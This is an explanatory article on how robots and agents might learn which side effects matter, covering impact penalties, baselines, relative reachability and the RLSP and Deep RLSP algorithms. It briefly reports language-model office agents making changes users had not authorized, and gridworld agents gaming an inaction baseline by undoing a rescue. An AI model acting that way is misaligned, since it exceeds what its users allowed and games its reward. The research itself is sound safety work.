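# Learning which side effects matter from environmental regularities without human labels

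## What problem are learned cost weights meant to solve?

In AI research, a side effect is a change that an AI system causes but that its task did not require. The standard example is a robot that has to cross a room to reach a door, with a vase standing on the shortest path. The designer has rewarded the robot only for reaching the door, so it takes the shortest path and breaks the vase. The robot is working correctly, because breaking the vase was the best policy under its reward. Other side effects are neutral, and a few are welcome. Some researchers study whether a robot could learn how bad each kind of change is from regularities in the world, without anyone labeling outcomes as good or bad.

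Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A state is a full description of the room at one moment, including where the robot and chairs are and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the robot can do in one step, such as rolling forward. The dynamics are the rules or probabilities for which state comes next, given the current state and action. Under this room's dynamics, driving into a vase breaks it and no action mends it. A policy assigns an action to each state. The reward is a number the robot collects as it acts, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as the number of broken vases.

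A robot may have a perfect model of its dynamics and predict exactly what it will break, but still lack a cost weight for how bad the breakage is. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) makes the same distinction using the example of a scratched wall. A robot can observe the scratch it made and still have no information that the scratch is undesirable.

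A designer who foresees that a robot might break a vase can add a negative reward for breaking it. But Amodei, Olah and colleagues point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that there are many different kinds of "vase", including electrical sockets the robot might short out and walls it might damage. If the reward covers only one aspect of a large environment, the robot is indifferent to the rest and will accept a major disruption there for a tiny gain on the task. In one case that Saisubramanian and colleagues collected from real products, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.

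Software agents show the same gap. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both since superseded), on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorized, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked it to answer a customer's email. The share was 12.8% among runs that met the user's goal. Much of this came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before acting; on unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. To count these cases, the researchers had to specify in advance which changes each task allowed, which is feasible for 201 office tasks but much less feasible for a household.

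### The frame problem, for rewards

AI researchers met a related difficulty in the late 1960s, when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, one saying that painting an object gives it a new colour and the other that moving an object gives it a new position. If someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, the rules don't imply that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. Adding a rule for each property that each action leaves unchanged would fix this, but M actions and N properties would require almost M × N extra rules. Logicians have more or less solved this technical problem by formalizing the default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

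Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, applied the analogy to rewards. Designers say what the robot should do but forget to say what should stay the same. The analogy is limited because the logicians' default is a prediction, and usually a true one, since moving a table does not repaint it. A reward needs a default about value, and "change is bad" is a much less reliable rule, if only because the robot has to change something to be useful.

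The philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection to the logical default also applies here. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Switching the fridge off makes every particle in the universe lose the property of being a fridgeon. Whether an action changes a few things or nearly everything therefore depends on which properties one counts.

### A penalty with weights

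An impact penalty turns the default into arithmetic. It subtracts from the task reward an amount that grows with how much the agent has changed. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave an early version, U = u − μR, in which u is the utility of the task, R measures impact and μ sets how much impact matters. Spelled out over features, the penalty looks like this:

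R(s) = T(s) − λ · Σᵢ wᵢ · |fᵢ(s) − fᵢ(b)|

T(s) is the task reward in state s, and fᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in that state. The baseline b is the state the designer compares s with. Each cost weight wᵢ measures how bad a change in feature i is relative to other changes, and λ (lambda) sets how much the whole penalty counts relative to the task reward.

Suppose the robot has two routes to the door. The direct route breaks the vase, while the detour pushes a chair aside and wears a patch of carpet. Each feature goes from 0 to 1 when it changes, and λ is 1. The direct route earns a reward of 10, and the detour earns 9 because it takes longer.

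| Route | Task reward | Broken vase | Moved chair | Worn carpet | Total with weights 1, 1, 1 | Total with weights 10, 1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Detour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7.5 |

With equal weights, the robot breaks the vase because the direct route causes one change and the detour causes two. Adjusting λ does not help, because the direct route scores 10 − λ and the detour scores 9 − 2λ, which is lower for every λ ≥ 0. With the unequal weights, the detour scores higher than the direct route once λ exceeds about 0.12, and higher than not moving, which scores zero, until λ reaches 6.

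Equal weights are not neutral either, because the penalty depends on the units used. Measuring the chair's movement in centimetres instead of metres makes its contribution to the penalty a hundred times larger.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the same failure in an imagined chemical plant. The controller is rewarded for production and penalized for the total mass of waste, so it chooses a reaction that produces a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste but harms nobody. A high λ shuts the plant down, while a low one risks releasing the toxic waste. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) relays a more extreme case, in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount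 of mass by comparison.

Someone or something has to supply the weights of 10, 1 and 0.5, along with a very large number of others for a real building. Learning is meant to supply them.

### The baseline

The formula also doesn't specify b. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues compared three choices of b in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares.

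- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the designer switched the agent on. It penalizes changes that other people make too, so in one test the agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it.
- The inaction baseline is the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing since the start. The customer now eats in peace, but an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back to break, since that is what would have happened without it.
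- The stepwise-inaction baseline is the state that would have come about had the agent skipped only its latest action. This removes the motive to undo a rescue, provided that the comparison also runs forward in time to catch delayed effects.

Even the stepwise version needs a sensible definition of "doing nothing". If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues noted that a driving agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline spills it too.

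### What reachability adds

Perhaps the dynamics alone could supply the weights. A broken vase stays broken and a moved chair can go back, and that difference is a plain fact about the room. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, builds on it. Write ρ(s→x) for the reachability of state x from state s. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, shrinks with the number of steps that the best policy needs to get there, and is 0 if no policy can. In the undiscounted version the number of steps drops out, and only the chance of ever arriving counts. With N states in all, the deviation from the baseline is

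d(s; b) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(ρ(b→x) − ρ(s→x), 0)

The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which that vase is intact, and each of those states adds to the penalty.

The averaging in relative reachability matters because a simpler penalty, which measures only whether the agent can still return to the baseline, reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act. After that, breaking a hundred more vases adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, called this a "what the hell effect". In a test where every route to the goal required moving a box irreversibly, agents with the simpler penalty pushed the box into a corner, while agents with relative reachability took a longer route and left it where it could still be moved.

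However, relative reachability gives the wrong result in the room with the vase. Three features with two values each make eight combinations. Breaking the vase puts four of them out of reach, so the undiscounted penalty is one half. On the detour, moving the chair adds no penalty because the robot can push it back, but no action restores a worn carpet, so wearing it also puts four combinations out of reach. The penalties are equal and the direct route is quicker, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase. The measure gives changes different weights, but it bases them on how many states each change cuts off, and a worn carpet cuts off as many as a broken vase.

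The measure also penalizes irreversible effects that people want, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the reward for the omelette will outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the small gain from a shortcut will not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. This works when the task reward function rewards the effect in question.

A penalty on irreversible changes can discourage actions that people want. Shah and colleagues tested the relative reachability penalty with a toy train that stops unless someone gives it a fresh battery, from a supply that is never replenished. When the task reward covered both keeping the train running and getting the robot to a purple door, the agent succeeded only if the penalty was small. When the reward covered only reaching the door, the agent failed at every penalty setting and let the train run down. Using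 up a battery is irreversible, so the penalty counts it as a loss, even though the people in the example would gladly have used one to keep the train running.

Attainable utility preservation compares how well an agent could pursue a set of goals, rather than which states it could reach. In these early tests, it too treated all states and goals alike. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state its own weight and learning the weights from human feedback. Krakovna later said on the podcast AXRP that a useful measure probably needs some information about what people want. Whether that information can come from sources other than human feedback is an open question.

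### What "without human labels" excludes

A label is a human judgement supplied for training. Learning "without human labels" therefore excludes ratings or comparisons of outcomes, corrections of the agent's actions, and demonstrations chosen or performed to show the agent what to do. It also excludes asking a supervisor which features the agent may change. Weights that a designer sets by hand are also excluded, because the system hasn't learned them.

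Learning "without human labels" can still use evidence of how people live. A tidy room or a repair manual may reveal a good deal about what people value, and nobody made either of them to train a robot. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), an algorithm by Shah and colleagues, infers preferences from the state in which a robot finds a room. It counts as label-free on this definition, even though it depends entirely on what the people in the room did earlier. Researchers may also use human judgements to grade a finished system, but a grade becomes a label once they use it to adjust the system.

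A method can meet this definition and still depend on human choices in at least five places.

- Features. In the experiments on RLSP, the researchers wrote "number of broken vases" into the list of features by hand, so the robot had only to find the sign and size of a weight. Less obvious choices matter too: Amodei and colleagues observe that the representation can decide whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.
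- Training data. Somebody decides which homes, users and texts a system learns from. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the danger of a robot vacuum catching the hair of a person lying on the floor emerged only after the product reached Asia.
- The simulator. Designers build it, and it leaves out what they leave out. Shah and colleagues gave their algorithm the true dynamics, and Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing.
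- The model of human behaviour. To read preferences from what people did, a method has to assume how people choose. RLSP treats them as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they pick better actions with exponentially higher probability, and it also needs an estimate of how long they have been acting.
- Lambda. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each gridworld and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of the designer's true preferences. Shah and colleagues also tuned the trade-off for every method they compared.

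Tuning λ in this way brings human judgement back into training, though the designer only has to choose one number, not judge every vase. That number is hard to get right. A designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that with a fixed step size, the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations, although someone still has to decide what counts as a violation.

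## How can the state of a room reveal what its occupants care about?

The state of a room reflects what the people who use it want. If a vase beside a path that its owner walks every day is still whole after months, the owner has probably been stepping around it. Shah and colleagues built RLSP on this observation. The algorithm searches for preferences that would have led the occupant to leave the room as the robot finds it.

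RLSP is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that explains someone's behaviour. Such methods usually need a record of what the person did at each step, but RLSP uses only the state of the room at the end. Shah and colleagues call the room's occupant Alice.

Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain the idea in terms of effort. Keeping a vase intact in a busy room takes care, so Alice would do it under only a small share of the reward functions she might have. Dust settles on a vase whatever she wants, so a dusty vase is no evidence that she likes dust. A clean floor, like an intact vase, suggests that Alice wants it that way. If she wanted it dirty, she would have dirtied it, and if she were indifferent, she would eventually have walked in with dirty shoes.

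### An intact vase as evidence

Suppose Alice has crossed the room 10 times. Each time she picked one of two equally short routes, one of which breaks the vase. The robot finds the vase intact and compares two hypotheses about her.

If Alice is indifferent to the vase, she takes each route half the time. The vase survives only if she takes the safe route on all 10 crossings, which has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024.

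Now suppose that breaking the vase costs her 3 units of reward. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so the safe route has weight e⁰ = 1 and the other route has weight e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. She takes the safe route with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.953, and the vase survives all 10 crossings with probability about 0.615.

The intact vase is therefore about 630 times as probable if Alice cares as it is if she doesn't. The robot multiplies its initial odds that she cares by this ratio, so odds of 100 to 1 against would become about 6 to 1 in favour.

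The robot would learn much less from a broken vase. An indifferent Alice would almost certainly break it, but a careful Alice would also break it 38% of the time, because she could slip on any of her 10 crossings. The evidence would favour indifference by only 2.6 to 1.

The 630 is also fragile. The table keeps Alice's cost at 3 and varies the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Chance of an intact vase if Alice is indifferent | Chance if breaking it costs her 3 | Ratio |
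|---|---|---|---|
| 10 crossings, equally short routes | 0.001 | 0.615 | 630 |
| 2 crossings | 0.25 | 0.907 | 3.6 |
| No crossings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 crossings, but passing the vase costs 3 in extra walking | 0.615 | 0.976 | 1.6 |
| 10 crossings, but the vase breaks only one time in ten when Alice takes that route | 0.599 | 0.647 | 1.1 |
| An even chance of 10 crossings or none | 0.500 | 0.808 | 1.6 |

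If Alice never crossed the room, the vase would be intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learns nothing from seeing it intact. The robot also learns almost nothing if she had no reason to go near the vase or if the vase was hard to break.

In the example, a cost of 5 makes the intact vase more probable than a cost of 3 does (0.935 against 0.615), and higher costs make it more probable still, so the evidence alone would push the estimated cost up without limit. Shah and colleagues limit the estimate with a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped curve that treats very large weights as improbable in advance. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of the cost is about 1.6 after 10 crossings and 3.4 after 100. The crossings therefore show that breaking the vase is bad, but the estimate of how bad depends partly on the standard deviation the designer chose.

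### How the algorithm works

A real room has many features and a very large number of possible pasts. RLSP assumes that Alice acted for T steps before the robot arrived, and that her reward in any state is a weighted sum of its features, r(s) = Σᵢ θᵢ · fᵢ(s). The algorithm has to find the list of weights, θ (theta). RLSP needs no baseline because these weights apply to the features themselves, rather than to differences from a baseline as in an impact penalty. The weights can also be positive, so RLSP can represent a change that Alice would welcome.

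The algorithm starts with a guess at θ and improves it as follows.

1. It models Alice's choices under the current guess. The probability that she takes action a in state s is

   π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the reward she can expect between now and the robot's arrival if she takes action a, and V(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann-rational rule from the example.

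2. It works out the probability of each history τ (tau), meaning a full sequence of states and actions that Alice might have gone through:

   p(τ | θ) = p(start) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This multiplies the chance of the starting state by two factors for every step: the chance that Alice chooses that step's action and the chance that the dynamics then lead to the next state.

3. It adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in s₀, the state the robot observed:

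   p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

   The total is the probability that someone with preferences θ would have left the room looking like this.

4. It calculates the gradient, the direction in which to adjust θ so that this probability rises fastest:

   ∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) · ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

Each history contributes the adjustment that would make that history more probable, weighted in the average by the history's probability given the observed room.

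5. It adjusts θ by a small amount in that direction, adds the pull of the prior, and returns to the first step until the weights settle.

If the dynamics are deterministic, the adjustment for a single history is the amount of each feature in that history minus the amount the modelled Alice would produce on average from the same starting state. In the ten-crossings example, an Alice with a cost of zero would take the vase-breaking route five times on average. Only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of routes leaves the vase whole, and it never includes that route. The gap of five pushes the cost up. At a cost of about 1.6, the modelled Alice would still take the vase-breaking route an average of 1.6 times in ten, but the prior pushes the cost down just as strongly, so the estimate stops there.

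For simplicity, the example treats each crossing as a separate decision, but in RLSP Alice plans ahead. A broken vase stays broken, so if it lowers her reward by 3 after every crossing, breaking it early loses her far more reward than breaking it late. Accounting for this raises the chance of an intact vase from 0.615 to about 0.95, and the ratio from 630 to about 970.

Listing every possible history is impractical even in a small world, since five actions over 20 steps give about 95 trillion action sequences. Shah and colleagues instead work forward one time step at a time. For each state, they keep running totals of the probability that Alice is there and the contribution to the gradient from all the paths that lead there. The amount of computation grows with the number of states, which is manageable in a gridworld but not in a house. They also tried drawing random samples of θ to get a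 range of plausible preferences. This was slower and noisier, although a range would let the robot identify the features it was unsure about.

### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds. For each one, they wrote a true reward that covered everything Alice wanted and a specified reward that usually omitted some of it. The robot received the specified reward and observed the room as Alice had left it, and the researchers scored its behaviour by the true reward.

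The inferred reward would make a poor test by itself. RLSP assumes that Alice was pursuing her preferences when she arrived at s₀, so it tends to rate s₀ as the best state available, and a robot following that reward would mostly do nothing. The researchers therefore added the two rewards together:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

Here λ multiplies the task reward, so a larger λ makes the robot favour the task. A larger λ had the opposite effect in the impact penalty.

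They compared RLSP with three other policies:

- one that followed the specified reward alone;
- one that also paid a penalty for any difference between the present features and those of the starting state;
- one that also paid the relative reachability penalty, with the inaction baseline.

In the first world, the robot has to reach a purple door, and a vase stands on the direct path. Alice had walked through the room without breaking the vase, so RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight. It also gave standing on carpet a small positive weight, because the paths to Alice's door mostly ran over carpets. The robot reached the door without breaking the vase, as it also did under both penalties.

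The toy train world adds a train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. RLSP learned that broken trains are bad and gave no weight to the train's position, since the train moves regardless of what Alice wants. The policy that penalized differences from the starting state broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is.

The apple world has three trees and a basket, and the specified reward is zero. The basket was empty when Alice started and held two apples when the robot arrived. Apples don't end up in a basket unless someone puts them there, so RLSP gave a positive weight to apples in the basket, and the robot picked more. With either penalty instead, the robot picked none.

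In the battery world, where the relative reachability penalty discouraged the robot from replacing a train's battery, only one of the two spare batteries remained and the train was still running. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and the robot delivered the last battery even when its instructions mentioned only the door. But RLSP also gave batteries a negative weight, since someone who wanted fewer batteries would leave the room in nearly the same state as someone who wanted a running train. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem as ill-posed, because many different rewards can produce the same behaviour. The mistake was harmless in the gridworld, but in a house with a drawer full of batteries, the same weight would reward the robot for throwing them away.

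In the last world, a vase is far from any path Alice would have taken but directly on the robot's path. RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase.

| Policy | Vase | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, train in the instructions | Batteries, only the door in the instructions | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified reward only | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Failed | Failed |
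| Penalty for differences from the start | Succeeded | Failed | Failed | Only with a small penalty | Failed | Succeeded |
| Relative reachability | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Only with a small penalty | Failed | Succeeded |
| RLSP, knowing where Alice started | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

RLSP has the best results in the table, but its lead comes from the apples and batteries worlds, where the robot had to do something that its instructions left out or that a penalty discouraged. In the three worlds that only required it to avoid damage, relative reachability succeeded every time and RLSP failed once. The researchers designed the worlds to display the algorithm's properties, so the results show what kinds of preference a room can reveal but give little evidence of how often real rooms reveal them. They were also unsure whether learning tasks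 this way is desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it had inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

### The vase that nobody walked past

The far-away vase is close to the "no crossings" row of the earlier table. Alice could have broken it only by going well out of her way, and she would have no reason to do that even if she didn't care about vases. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that the histories in which she reaches the vase are all long and improbable, so they add little to the sum. The vase would probably be intact whether or not she cared about vases. In the table, a detour whose effort equals the value of the vase already reduces the ratio from 630 to 1.6.

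In that test, Shah and colleagues gave RLSP Alice's exact starting state. They then replaced it with a uniform prior, which treats every possible starting state as equally probable. RLSP's inference now included histories in which Alice started at the purple door and her shortest path to the black door went through the vase. An indifferent Alice would have broken the vase in those histories, so the intact vase was again evidence that she was not indifferent, and the robot walked around it.

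Oddly, the robot does better when it has less information about how the room started. Shah and colleagues say that the wider range of possible histories stops RLSP from overfitting to the few that fit a known start. That is fair, but in this room the robot made the right choice for a slightly wrong reason. It spared the vase only because it assigned some probability to Alice having walked past it, which she never did. It would have spared a worthless cardboard box in the same spot. In effect, uncertainty about the past acts as a mild default in favour of leaving fragile things alone.

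The default is mild because the uncertainty also weakens good evidence. If there is an even chance that Alice crossed the room 10 times or not at all, the ratio for the intact vase is 1.6, down from 630. In the experiments, the uniform prior likewise led RLSP to give broken vases a smaller negative weight in the first two worlds. It also gave apples a smaller positive weight, because the basket might have held one or two before Alice began. RLSP no longer inferred a false preference for carpets, since Alice did not cross them in many of the added histories. The robot still behaved correctly in all five worlds.

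### How long people have been in the room

Shah and colleagues also gave the algorithm wrong values of T, the number of steps Alice had been acting, and measured how much true reward the robot then earned.

The robot did worse when T was too short. If Alice has taken only one or two actions, they could have served almost any purpose, so RLSP's estimate of what she wants remains uncertain. The robot then falls back on its specified reward.

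When T was too long, RLSP still learned what to avoid but had trouble learning which tasks people wanted done. The longer a vase has supposedly survived, the more likely it seems that someone protects it. In the earlier example, a robot that assumes 10 crossings when there were 2 puts the odds at 630 to 1 instead of 3.6 to 1. That error makes the robot too careful, which does little harm in a room with a vase. With apples, RLSP learned too small a weight, because someone who picked only two in 100 steps can't have wanted them very much. In the battery world, the only history that fitted 100 steps was one in which Alice waited until the 98th to replace the battery, and hardly any preference explains that.

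Shah and colleagues concluded that performance degrades gracefully, since in the worst cases the robot did about as well as with the specified reward alone. They added that this might hold only in their gridworlds, because real people carry out long plans and a short T would capture only part of them. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) call RLSP highly sensitive to T. The first description fits the results for inferring things to avoid, and the second fits the results for inferring tasks.

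Chandra and colleagues removed the parameter by considering pasts of every length. Their algorithm treats the observed moment as equally likely to fall at any point in a person's sequence of actions. RLSP instead assumes that the robot arrives just as Alice finishes, which would be a bad assumption for a living room full of moving boxes, where the move is probably still under way. They also build each possible past backwards from the observed state, so every simulated past ends in that state. Ten samples for each possible goal gave results comparable to those of an earlier method that needed more than 300,000.

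The researchers then showed 200 people similar snapshots, such as a figure near one of three gems in a small maze, and asked what the figure's goal was. The algorithm's answers correlated strongly with theirs, so people seem to infer goals from a still scene in roughly this way. But the algorithm chooses from a list of goals that the researchers supply, and it doesn't penalize damage done along the way.

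### What the robot has to know already

A single state can reveal this much only because the robot already knows a good deal, above all the environment's dynamics. RLSP uses the dynamics to infer that the vase would have stayed broken, that the train moves by itself and that apples do not. In the earlier table, the ratio fell from 630 to 1.1 when the vase broke one time in ten instead of every time, with the same person and the same room. A robot that overestimated how fragile things are would therefore draw confident conclusions from very weak evidence, and one that did not know that dust settles by itself would have to conclude that Alice put it there.

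A robot can't learn the dynamics from one state, but Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that it could learn them as it acts and revise its estimate of Alice's preferences as its simulations improve. Deep RLSP, a later version of the method for larger environments, uses learned models to sample possible pasts.

RLSP also needs to be given a list of features. If the reward could assign any number to any state, a reward of 1 for the room's exact arrangement and 0 for every other would explain the room well, and it would rule out moving a chair. A short list of sensible features excludes such explanations, but RLSP then can't protect anything the list omits.

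RLSP assumes that only one person acted in the simulated past. If one occupant of a shared flat keeps the table clear and another covers it with papers, RLSP would have to explain the half-covered table as the work of one person with fairly weak preferences about it. RLSP also infers preferences only from what people brought about or prevented by acting, so it would miss their preference for breathable air.

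Alice also has to know what she is doing. Boltzmann-rational people make random mistakes, and fewer of them when more is at stake. A new tenant who hasn't yet discovered the safe route makes a different kind of mistake. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to act well. They consider two kinds of learner, one whose average regret vanishes over time and one who gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational. They prove guarantees for some combinations of learner and algorithm, and show that no guarantee is possible for others. Their observer sees the learner's actions, which RLSP does not.

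### When the task requires a change

People give a robot a task because they want something to change, but the reward inferred from the room mostly favours keeping things as they are. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. For example, Alice may ask the robot to tidy her messy room, but RLSP will not have learned from the room that she likes it clean.

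Adding the two rewards can fail here because λ must be large enough for the robot to do its task but small enough for it to avoid side effects. Suppose the robot earns a task reward of 1 for each book it puts back on the shelf, and a shortcut through the vase would save time worth 2. From the state of the room, RLSP has inferred a penalty of 1.6 for breaking the vase and 0.5 for removing a book from the floor. The robot tidies only if λ is above 0.5 and spares the vase only if λ is below 0.8, so a designer who tunes carefully can find a value that works. If the inferred penalty for removing a book were 1 instead, no value would work, because λ would have to be both above 1 and below 0.8.

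Shah and colleagues also tried combining the rewards by centring the prior on the specified reward before running RLSP. This amounts to expecting that Alice's past behaviour served the same goals as her instructions, but she probably gave the instructions because she wanted to change the state she had produced. Although this method looks more principled than simply adding the rewards, the two performed about equally well in the experiments, with a slight advantage for addition.

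Two of the same researchers returned to the problem in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021). They treat a conflict between two inferred rewards as a sign that at least one of them rests on a false assumption, and they keep a range of possible rewards instead of a single sum. Their method simulates an agent that sometimes follows one reward and sometimes the other, then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that would explain the mixed behavior. Repeating this with different mixtures produces the range. They proved that a robot following any reward in the range does at least as well, by the true reward, as it would by following the worse of the two originals.

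They tested this in a gridworld kitchen, where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or avocado toast. None of these steps is reversible. One reward favoured cake and the other toast, so the sensible choice was to make dough, which both require, and wait for Alice to say more. Their method and a variant of it were the least likely to let the reward for toast overwhelm the reward for cake, although both occasionally did nothing at all. In another test, RLSP supplied one of the rewards. Because there was a cake in the kitchen, RLSP gave cakes a weight of about 0.1 and everything else almost none. The hand-written reward also favoured cake, and the robot baked another one under six of the seven methods of combination, including simple addition, which shows that agreement between two sources doesn't protect against an error they share.

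For the messy room, Shah and colleagues proposed dividing the inferred reward in two. One part would describe the task Alice was carrying out, such as going to the black door. The other, which they call the frame, would describe what she wanted to stay the same, such as the vase being whole. The robot would keep the frame, drop Alice's old task and add its own:

θ_final = θ_frame + λ · θ_spec

In the book example, removing Alice's old task would also remove the preference for books on the floor, and any λ between 0 and 0.8 would then work.

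One snapshot of one person doesn't show which preferences belong to the task and which to the frame. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest looking at many people who pursue different tasks but share the same frame, or at one person whose tasks change over time. Preferences that stay constant while the tasks vary would belong to the frame. Their experiments did not include this proposal. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) notes that earlier research on inverse reinforcement learning had already divided rewards into a task-specific part and a part shared by all tasks.

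The closest test of the idea is *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* by Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023). Their example is a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They look for actions that would have earned an expert more reward but that the expert chose not to take, which is the same reasoning as with the vase beside the busy path. With a single task, the method tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Demonstrations of several tasks reduce this problem, because an action the expert avoids in one task may be routine in another. In simulated control problems, this produced tighter constraints. But the expert was demonstrating safe behaviour for the robot's benefit, so the demonstrations are labels, and the study did not test whether ordinary traces in many rooms could replace them.

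Shah and colleagues also considered having the robot report the conflict and ask Alice what she wants. In the messy room, that would take one question. Her answer would also be a label, but she would need to give one only when the state of the room conflicts with her instructions.

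## Does inference from the present state work outside small simulated worlds?

RLSP sums over every possible history, which is practical in a gridworld but not in a house, where positions and speeds vary continuously and the states can't be enumerated. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the full sum with a sample of plausible pasts. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, uses neural networks for most of what RLSP did by enumeration.

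### Simulating backwards

A simulator makes it easy to sample possible futures by repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result. Deep RLSP samples possible pasts in much the same way, using two learned models to step backward from the observed state. The inverse policy predicts which action the person took just before a given state, and the inverse dynamics model predicts which state that action started from. Both learn from ordinary forward simulations, which record the state and action that preceded each new state.

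A third network, the encoder, turns each state into a list of 30 numbers, which serve as the features. It learns to do this through reconstruction of the original state from those numbers. This is self-supervised learning because the correct answer is the input itself, so nobody has to label anything. As in RLSP, the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The algorithm looks for the weights θ by repeating four steps.

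1. Train a policy that does well under the current guess at θ.
2. Simulate backwards for T steps from the observed state, and add up the features along the way.
3. Simulate forwards for T steps from the point where each backward run ended, using the policy from step 1, and add up the features again.
4. Adjust θ in proportion to the difference:

   Δθ ∝ average of Σₜ φ(sₜ) over backward runs − average of Σₜ φ(sₜ) over forward runs

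Here φ(s) is the list of features of state s. The first average describes what the person must have done, and the second describes what someone with preferences θ would do from the same starting point.

In the intact vase example, suppose for simplicity that there are two hand-written features: whether the vase is broken, and how much dust is on it. The current guess is that Alice is indifferent to both, and she crosses the room 10 times. In the backward runs the vase is never broken, because it is intact at the end and broken vases don't mend. In the forward runs she breaks it on half of her first crossings, and it stays broken, so on average it is broken after 9 of the 10 crossings, and the difference is −9. With the learning rate that Lindner and colleagues used, 0.01, the weight on a broken vase falls by 0.09. Dust builds up equally in the backward and forward runs, so its weight stays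 at zero.

As the weight falls, the forward runs come to resemble the backward ones and the adjustments shrink. But Deep RLSP has no Gaussian prior to counteract them. In this example, the estimated penalty would keep growing slowly for as long as training lasted, so its size would depend on when the researchers stopped.

The inverse models learn from runs that start in many different states, so they carry no information about where the person began. Lindner and colleagues give the example of seeing Alice leave San Francisco airport. She probably took a different flight if she started in New York than if she started in Tokyo, but Deep RLSP can't use her starting point. In exchange, the algorithm is much less sensitive to T than RLSP was, and T can start at 1 and grow during training. The algorithm could also infer that Alice started in the observed state and did nothing, although this did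 not happen in the experiments.

Deep RLSP simulated no more than T = 10 steps into the past. Longer horizons, up to 30 steps, gave worse results, probably because errors accumulate with each backward step. Ten steps of a physics simulation cover only a moment of movement, whereas an intact vase beside a busy path is informative because it has survived for months. Deep RLSP also relied on the true simulator for its forward runs. With a learned model instead, the resulting policy worked inside the model but failed in the actual environment.

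### Why the features have to come first

According to Lindner and colleagues, the simpler approach of training one large network to learn both the features and the reward fails because a single state contains too little information to show which of its properties mattered. The network would probably learn the degenerate reward that RLSP's list of features excludes, which gives 1 to the exact state observed and 0 to every other. If the features are learned beforehand from many other states, the single observed state is needed only to set 30 weights.

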